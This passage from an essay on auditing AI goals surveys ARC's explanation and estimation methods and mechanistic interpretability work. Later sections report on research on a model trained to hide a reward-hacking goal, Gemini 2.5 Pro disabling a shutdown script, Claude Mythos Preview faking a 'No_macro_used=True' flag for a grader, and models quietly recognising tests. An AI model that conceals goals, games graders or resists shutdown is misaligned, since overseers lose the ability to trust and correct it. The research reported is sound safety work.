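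OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is closer to instruction-following. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The examples in such a document could in principle specify what its general words mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in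 hard cases. In those cases the model has to rely on the concepts it already has.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, not the goals their models learned, and both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of those aims. An auditor who approves every page has approved the intended pointer, but still has to find out which pointer training produced.

### Concepts that an AI might not share

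Another commenter on Wentworth's update accepts that natural abstractions exist but doubts that they include the concepts a good goal needs. The energy of a gas is a fact about the gas, but love, humor and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. How our values would change as we learned more and reflected may also depend on how our minds work, so an AI could agree with us about every ordinary case of love and still extend the concept differently to new cases. The commenter adds that an AI wouldn't form the concept of coherent extrapolated volition unless someone taught it, and that even then it is hard to see how anyone would point a search process at it.

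Language models do seem to have concepts of love and humor, since they discuss both sensibly and training to predict human writing strongly favors learning such concepts. That answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models' concepts match human ones in situations nobody has written about.

If the world model lacks some of the concepts a goal uses, the pointer has to include their definitions. Suppose a goal uses 100 concepts and the world model lacks five of them, each of which takes a megabyte to define. The pointer grows from about half a kilobyte to five megabytes, or roughly 1,700 pages. Developers could instead teach the system the missing concepts with examples, which would keep the pointer short, but the auditor would then have to find out what the system had learned from the examples.

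## The view that explanations need not be readable by people

The auditor in the earlier sections is a person who has to read something, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to remove the need for a human reader. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation as an object written in a formal language. The object may be as large as the network it explains and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm takes it as input and estimates how often the network will do something unacceptable.

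The estimate involves a network $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs, and a *catastrophe detector* $C$, a program that outputs 1 if the network's output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The auditor wants to know

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

Detecting a catastrophe rate of one in $10^{18}$ by running the network on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs. ARC gives an example of how using the network's structure can reduce that number. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and the network's workings make those conditions independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, the rate is $10^{-18}$, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it.

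Rao's complexity gap applies only to explanations shorter than the system, so it is not an obstacle to this view. But the auditor receives a number instead of a readable explanation, and needs a reason to trust that number.

### Proofs about a small transformer

A proof would be the best reason to trust an explanation that people can't read. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, were accurate. Each took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right for 99.92% of inputs. The researchers could prove this by checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but this method wasn't feasible for more than four numbers.

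Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. Each network assigns a share of its attention to each number and then copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used facts like these to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

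| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the known mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row. The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than the first, but it can't rule out that the network is wrong almost 30% of the time.

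The unexplained parts of the network weaken the guarantee. They look like noise, and a proof must cover the worst case, in which the noise does as much damage as possible. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1, but a proof must cover a total of 1.0. In a deep network, each layer's errors also feed into the next.

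ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A tight proof would have to show that the errors don't interact in a structured way, and a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but ARC considered a proof out of reach. AI systems have since proved other things that seemed out of reach in 2024, which weakens this argument. Still, a large network has an enormous number of interactions between errors, and every new network would need a new proof.

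### Best guesses instead of worst cases

ARC's alternative is the *heuristic explanation*, which is based on the assumption that there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. The estimate for the 100 errors is about 0.1, and it changes if someone shows that the errors tend to have the same sign.

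In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this to the transformer that finds the largest number, estimating the average probability it gives to the right answer. According to ARC, the explanation roughly follows the proof in the middle row of the table but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

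However, unnoticed structure can make the estimate badly wrong, and an auditor worries most about a system that is hiding something. ARC hopes to become confident by searching thoroughly, so it needs a way to tell whether an explanation has left anything out.

### Counting the surprise

*Surprise accounting* is ARC's answer. It measures in bits how surprising a behavior still is once one has an explanation, and adds the surprise in the explanation itself:

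$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves take the same inputs, and each half has seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

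Without an explanation, each TRUE output carries 1 bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits. The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE then carries $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits of surprise, and the 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits.

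The NOT gates also follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, both do or neither does. This takes 15 more bits and makes the two halves tend to have opposite values. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half with each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of a TRUE rises to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$.

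Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This pattern takes 7 bits to describe and explains everything, because it means that one half always computes the opposite of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
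| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only 15.08, so a search that kept only large improvements would have dropped the pattern and missed the full explanation.

ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then copying and negating it. This fixed 23 choices that could have gone another way. The explanation also has 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC says it fully understands a trained network when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied, which can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorized unrelated facts.

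Surprise accounting resembles *minimum description length*, a method that chooses the model with the smallest total of its own length and the length of the data given the model. Sophistication uses a similar two-part description. But minimum description length would replace the circuit with the shortest model of its 256 TRUE outputs, "always TRUE", which doesn't explain how the circuit works. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit and is used to explain why it behaves this way. An auditor who knows only that a system has always behaved well has a short model of the data, but that model gives no reason to expect the behavior to continue.

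The count depends on prior expectations. Treating AND and OR as equally likely is natural in this circuit, but a trained network has no such obvious starting point.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

In practice ARC now mostly uses an easier test, which is whether an estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. Its *Matching Sampling Principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible with the right explanation. For every type of network $M$, there should be an estimator $G$ such that any parameters $\theta$ have an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than $\theta$, for which

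$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)])^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and $G$ may take about as long as drawing them. The context $c$ works like a randomly chosen question about the network. Without it, the explanation could just be the answer to the only question that $G$ would be given.

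The estimate must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but its rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis predicts that a network with 100-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives $100/2^{100}$, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the prediction of 0 for the rest. This is counterintuitive but suits auditing, where the fear is that a system behaves well only on the inputs people try. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can answer 1 once it has that explanation.

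A researcher at ARC illustrates the rule with the Liouville function $\lambda(i)$, which is +1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. One could estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the first $2^{30}$ whole numbers, about a billion, by sampling, which means computing $\lambda$ for $m$ of them and dividing the sum by $m$. A mechanistic estimator could instead start from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values are unrelated, which gives an estimate of zero. After computing the same $m$ values, it would still estimate zero for each of the others, so it would divide the sum by $2^{30}$.

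If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about $1/2^{15}$ from zero, or one part in 33,000. It would take about a billion samples to do as well as the initial guess. Mathematicians had already proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. The researcher called the other assumption unproven, but said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 has since settled. The hypothesis limits the growth of the sum of the values to roughly the rate for coin tosses. That is enough for this estimate, but it doesn't make the values independent in every respect.

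### Estimating the output of a random network

ARC's most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a fixed function to each result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

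A single neuron shows why this can work. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the researchers track their *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the rest measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve. *Cumulant propagation* computes the cumulants of each layer in turn, starting from those of the inputs. It ignores cumulants above some order $K$, and for a network of width $n$ the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

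Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the depth is fixed, the network is wide, the tolerance is small and the activation function is a polynomial. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

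The results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers estimated how often a particular value in the network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for events about a hundred times rarer than that. An auditor could use this kind of method to estimate the probability of a failure that had never occurred in testing.

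However, these networks had random weights, so they had no goals. Wu and colleagues say the method would not work throughout training, because training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. ARC has also made progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but it had not fully solved the problem for these networks when it wrote about them. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd have since launched a public contest to improve ARC's methods for random networks.

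### AlgZoo

Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. ARC spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of the three case studies is a model with 10 parameters that takes only two numbers as input, so it just has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output is made of six linear pieces, and ARC worked out the error rate by checking each piece. The explanation used 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits to say which of two coefficients was larger in four of the pieces, and about 22 bits for the two pieces in which the coefficients almost matched. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly equals the amount of selection in training,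 which would make this a full understanding of the model.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. This was the largest network ARC thought it more or less fully understood.

The third has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one isn't feasible. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others help track what the largest would be if some recent number were left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and it couldn't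 turn what it knew into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough.

Two readers have since partly explained the network. One found that a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, accounts for about 99% of the variation in four of the neurons. The other found that removing almost any neuron seriously damages the network, and also divided its behavior into linear stretches that are easier to analyze. A third reader says that an unreleased tool calculates the accuracy from the weights as 95.3019%, exactly the figure that sampling gives. Independent sampling would need more than a hundred billion samples to be reliable to that many digits, so both figures probably came from the same test inputs, in which case the tool hasn't done what ARC asked for.

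It is discouraging that 432 parameters are too many when leading language models have at least hundreds of billions. ARC replies that it studied these networks by hand only as a warm-up, and that it wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC, describes its plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand, so perhaps training methods that find complicated behaviors can also find explanations for them. This history may make explanations look easier to find than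 they are, since mathematicians prefer problems they have some hope of solving, while training doesn't favor behaviors that are easy to explain. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

Cryptography provides a reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. ARC describes it as a way to scramble any program so that an efficient observer of the code can learn only what the program does on particular inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an auditor who had only the finished weights could do no better than run the network. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such weights, but ARC wants a method that would work even against an adversary.

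ARC therefore plans to track the training as it happens. In the "train and explain" version of the Matching Sampling Principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, has access to every random choice, and records each new piece of structure as it appears. It may take about as long as the training, which would roughly double the total computation. ARC's best guess is that the record should be some kind of compressed description, related to sophistication, but ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example that it fully understands.

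If this is right, an auditor who arrives after training can get an explanation only if the company produced one during training or repeats the run. The estimator also cannot check that the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable because a solution would come with a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness in training. An estimator that could verify explanations might take longer to run by a factor of the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a large model. But the guarantee holds only if the explaining algorithm is run correctly, and the company under audit would be the one running it.

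### Inputs from the real world

The principle assumes an exactly specified distribution of inputs, but nobody can specify what people will ask a language model. ARC accepts that one has to learn this from data, since deduction can't show how often people want help with homework. The researcher who describes the plan argues that sampling the model is risky because training may have shaped it to fool us, and that sampling the world doesn't carry this risk unless somebody has planted misleading data.

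A former ARC researcher asked how to separate facts about the world from behavior that needs explaining. An explanation can assume that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text. But if it could also assume that the model always behaves well when asked, it would assume what the auditor wants to find out. ARC's current answer relies on description length. The fact about Obama is short, but "this model always behaves well" has to specify the model, so it is about as long as the model itself, and a method that prefers short facts would not use it as a starting point. ARC hasn't tested this yet.

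### What the estimate is about

ARC's method is meant to let an auditor estimate how likely investigators would be to find something badly wrong, not to produce a statement such as "the system is trying to take over". The estimate should rise when the system starts trying to take over. If the system maximizes quantity 417, the auditor might never learn what that quantity is but could still learn that maximizing it tends to end badly.

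This works only if the detector recognizes a bad outcome. A system smarter than the detector might find outcomes that look fine but aren't. ARC has proposed addressing this with *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would learn why outcomes normally look good and raise an alarm when one looks good for a different reason, such as hacked cameras. But according to the researcher at ARC, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher can't say how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

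The method also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and the same researcher calls the choice of that function the most neglected part of the agenda. The candidates are versions of corrigibility and indirect normativity, which raise the same difficulties as specifying a good goal. A narrower function is much easier to write. Defining "opens a file without permission" might take only a few lines, but a low estimate would then be evidence only about that behavior.

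## The view that partial understanding is enough

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should stop aiming for the complete explanations of neural networks that ARC hopes for. He doubts that any current line of research will make an auditor nearly certain about a superhuman system. But he thinks tools that explain only part of a system can still give the auditor evidence they would otherwise lack.

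Nanda used to be more hopeful about interpretability. A deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder, so examining that computation appeared to be the realistic route to reliable safeguards. He now thinks this approach has problems as serious as those of judging an AI by what it says. The tools miss things, and nobody can measure how much without already knowing the correct explanation. Networks seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of messy special-case rules, and researchers have barely begun to explain those rules. Proving that a system contains no deceptive mechanism is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the network would be enough, or 99.99%.

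A weak tool can still help if it catches cases that the others miss. Suppose an auditor's behavioral tests miss 20% of dangerous systems and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 10% of dangerous systems get past both. If the internal check catches only systems that the behavioral tests also catch, 20% still get past both.

### Testing tools on tasks

The DeepMind team announced its change of course in late 2025. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that Templeton and colleagues used to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says the team tried for the first half of that year to improve how well the tool reconstructed a model's activity, but learned little about whether it was useful. The team learned more by trying it on specific tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at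 suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team now starts from a long-term aim, such as preventing future models from recognizing tests. It then picks a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure on today's models that would indicate progress toward that aim. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including reading the model's visible reasoning. They can usually explore freely for about two weeks before they have to check their findings against a task.

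Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. The researchers compared its internal activity on prompts describing a test with its activity on prompts describing a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model took the tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. They could do this without knowing how the model recognized tests. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behavior, though Nanda's team doubts this.

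Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

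### A model with a hidden goal

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues comes closest to the auditor's problem. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it. The goal was to do whatever would score highly with a reward model, a program that rates an AI's answers during training.

The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than just 47 separate behaviors.

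Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that multiple teams found the problem and that some made good use of interpretability tools. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that success relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. Some of the successful methods may therefore have amounted to searching for suspicious text. Training data would probably not contain documents describing the goals that developers worry about.

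### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce an answer. They replaced part of the network with 30 million features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. They then tested the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

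When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Swapping in features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs include uninterpretable "error nodes", which represent the difference between the original network and its replacement. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others.

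This second gap matters in one of their examples. A user asks for five times the cosine of 23,423 and mentions having got 4. The model works backward from the user's answer, divides 4 by 5, and reports 0.8 as the cosine. The graph shows the division but not why the model used the hint. An auditor interested in goals would want to know whether the model was trying to please the user or treating the hint as evidence.

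Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. They found a feature for the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversation format. One of the five untrained biases was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed features related to the biases, the chance that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the features influence behavior, but the researchers already knew what the goal was.

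### Translating activations into text

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's internal activity in English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the target model's state at one word piece, and writes a short description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. The researchers train both to make the recovered activation $\hat h$ close to the original $h$. If $\bar h$ is the average activation, their score is

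$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description has to leave out much of the information in an activation. It can be up to about 500 word pieces long, which is at most 8,300 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, while an activation of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 160,000 bits. Descriptions can still score high because much of an activation is predictable from its general subject.

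Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-goal audit with AI agents as the auditors. Agents with an NLA could identify the goal without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents either, but its weights started as a copy of the audited model's, so they already held some knowledge of those documents. An NLA that read activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while one that read them two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who chose the later layer might therefore have found those biases and missed the goal.

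Anthropic also uses NLAs to check models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this without the NLA, by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

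Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Descriptions of the model's activity interpreted the line as a way to mislead a grader, but its visible output never mentioned this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8 and again found apparent reasoning about a grader that the model never acknowledged.

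Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They read the NLA's descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and treated this as the error rate. The figure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Making the questions more realistic tended to lower the figure, as expected if the measure works. However, in a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the 50 points fell where the model discussed its suspicion. Reading every point is impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 word pieces.

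### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), they compared each claim in a description with the text the target model had been reading. They also gave another AI model only the descriptions and had it answer questions about the text and pick its true continuation from ten options.

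| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Descriptions can be informative but mostly wrong because they tend to get the theme right and invent the details. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was stating someone's real name, but gave three different names, all false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 and advise readers to trust themes and claims that recur at several points in a text.

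Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a sentence can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) proves a related result. If the verbalizer swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be the same, but a human reader would be badly misled. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs by the same method, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the score improved.

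Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. Scores run from 0%, which means the evidence doesn't help, to 100%, which means perfect ranking. An AI judge scored 12% with one model's descriptions and about 25% with another's, compared with 92 to 100% when given the conversation itself.

An auditor can usually read the conversation, so the harder test is whether NLAs reveal something the conversation doesn't show. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple formula trained on the activations could detect the hint's influence, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that none of the interpretability methods it studied helped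 an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. Such predictions matter a great deal for judging goals, because a system's goals are largely a matter of what it would do in other circumstances.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding 50 training steps that rewarded claims an AI judge could verify, but applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found cases where NLAs add information. For example, Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report.

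All these error rates are for claims that researchers can check against a text or an experiment. The auditor mostly wants to know what a system is trying to do, and nobody has measured how often the descriptions are right about that.

### What a partial explanation leaves out

A high reconstruction score, like a good Brier score, can hide a rare failure. If an explanation does no better than guessing the average on one input in 100,000, its score falls by less than about 0.00001. This hardly matters for many behaviors. If an account of how a model translates French fails on one sentence in 100,000, the result is probably one bad translation.

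When an auditor is checking a system's goal, the rare cases may be the ones that matter. A system may hide its goal in ordinary use, like the robot that went to corner A only until its trainers could no longer change it. An explanation can then account for nearly all of the system's ordinary behavior without mentioning the goal. A pointer to the goal might also take only 25 bits, so even a nearly complete explanation could easily leave it out.

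The model that Marks and colleagues trained shows how this could happen. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, which came mostly from a habit of recommending chocolate in anything to do with recipes. "It has learned to suggest chocolate" is therefore a fairly good explanation of the answer. But an auditor who collected 47 explanations like this could not have predicted the other five biases, while one who found the model's goal could have predicted all 52.

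Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, depend on the clean structure that current tools can find rather than on the messy tail, though he says he can't be sure. If he is right, incomplete tools have a better chance of catching deception than their overall scores suggest.

### The case for aiming higher

In 2025, Amodei hoped for much more than partial evidence. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found only 30 million features so far, while even a small model might contain a billion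 or more. The NLA error rates published in late 2026 suggest that reliable detection is still some way off.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks fully in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, so that each experiment gives only a few confusing clues. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can show all at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

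Gao points to progress on small networks. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and says a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. But the team trained new networks to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is not exact. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He sees this as a reason to keep going, since researchers can measure progress by passing increasingly strict tests.

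A commenter replies that no person could hold all the detail of a capable AI in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter sees little difference between Gao's program and the pragmatic one if Gao would accept less than certainty, but still wants the work to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

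Others worry about how proxy tasks affect research. One critic of the DeepMind team's plan argued that major discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. A defender answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

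In 2026 another critic argued that the pragmatic approach tries to judge research by both understanding and useful results, and that the demand for results will crowd out understanding. Research on a model's internals is slow and expensive. If it has to outperform less expensive methods that ignore the internals, only the projects that do so will survive, whether or not they taught anyone how models work. The critic thinks NLAs could fail by both standards, since nobody can trace a sentence in a description to a part of the activation, and the sentence may describe thoughts the model never had.

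The first half of this criticism seems right about NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the verbalizer a black box. But a proxy task can also test understanding directly, as the hidden-goal audit did. The reconstruction score for NLAs, which resembles the measure that Nanda's team gave up on in 2024, was misleading. Tests on specific tasks revealed the problem.

It is harder to find a proxy task that resembles the auditor's job. The reward-model goal was unusually easy to put into words because its designers had written documents about it. If a system maximizes quantity 417, a verbalizer may be unable to express that goal in words. Researchers could practice on a model whose goal arose by itself in training, but they would have no known answer to check their findings against.

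## How large learned goals are in networks that have been studied

If a goal is a short pointer, researchers who find one inside a network should be able to describe it in very few bits to a reader who has the rest of the network. They have done something like this in a handful of cases. The easiest to follow involve small game-playing networks, where it is easy to see what the goal might be.

### Moving the cheese

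Langosco and colleagues, who made the CoinRun agent, also trained a 3.5-million-parameter network to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to find out why in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

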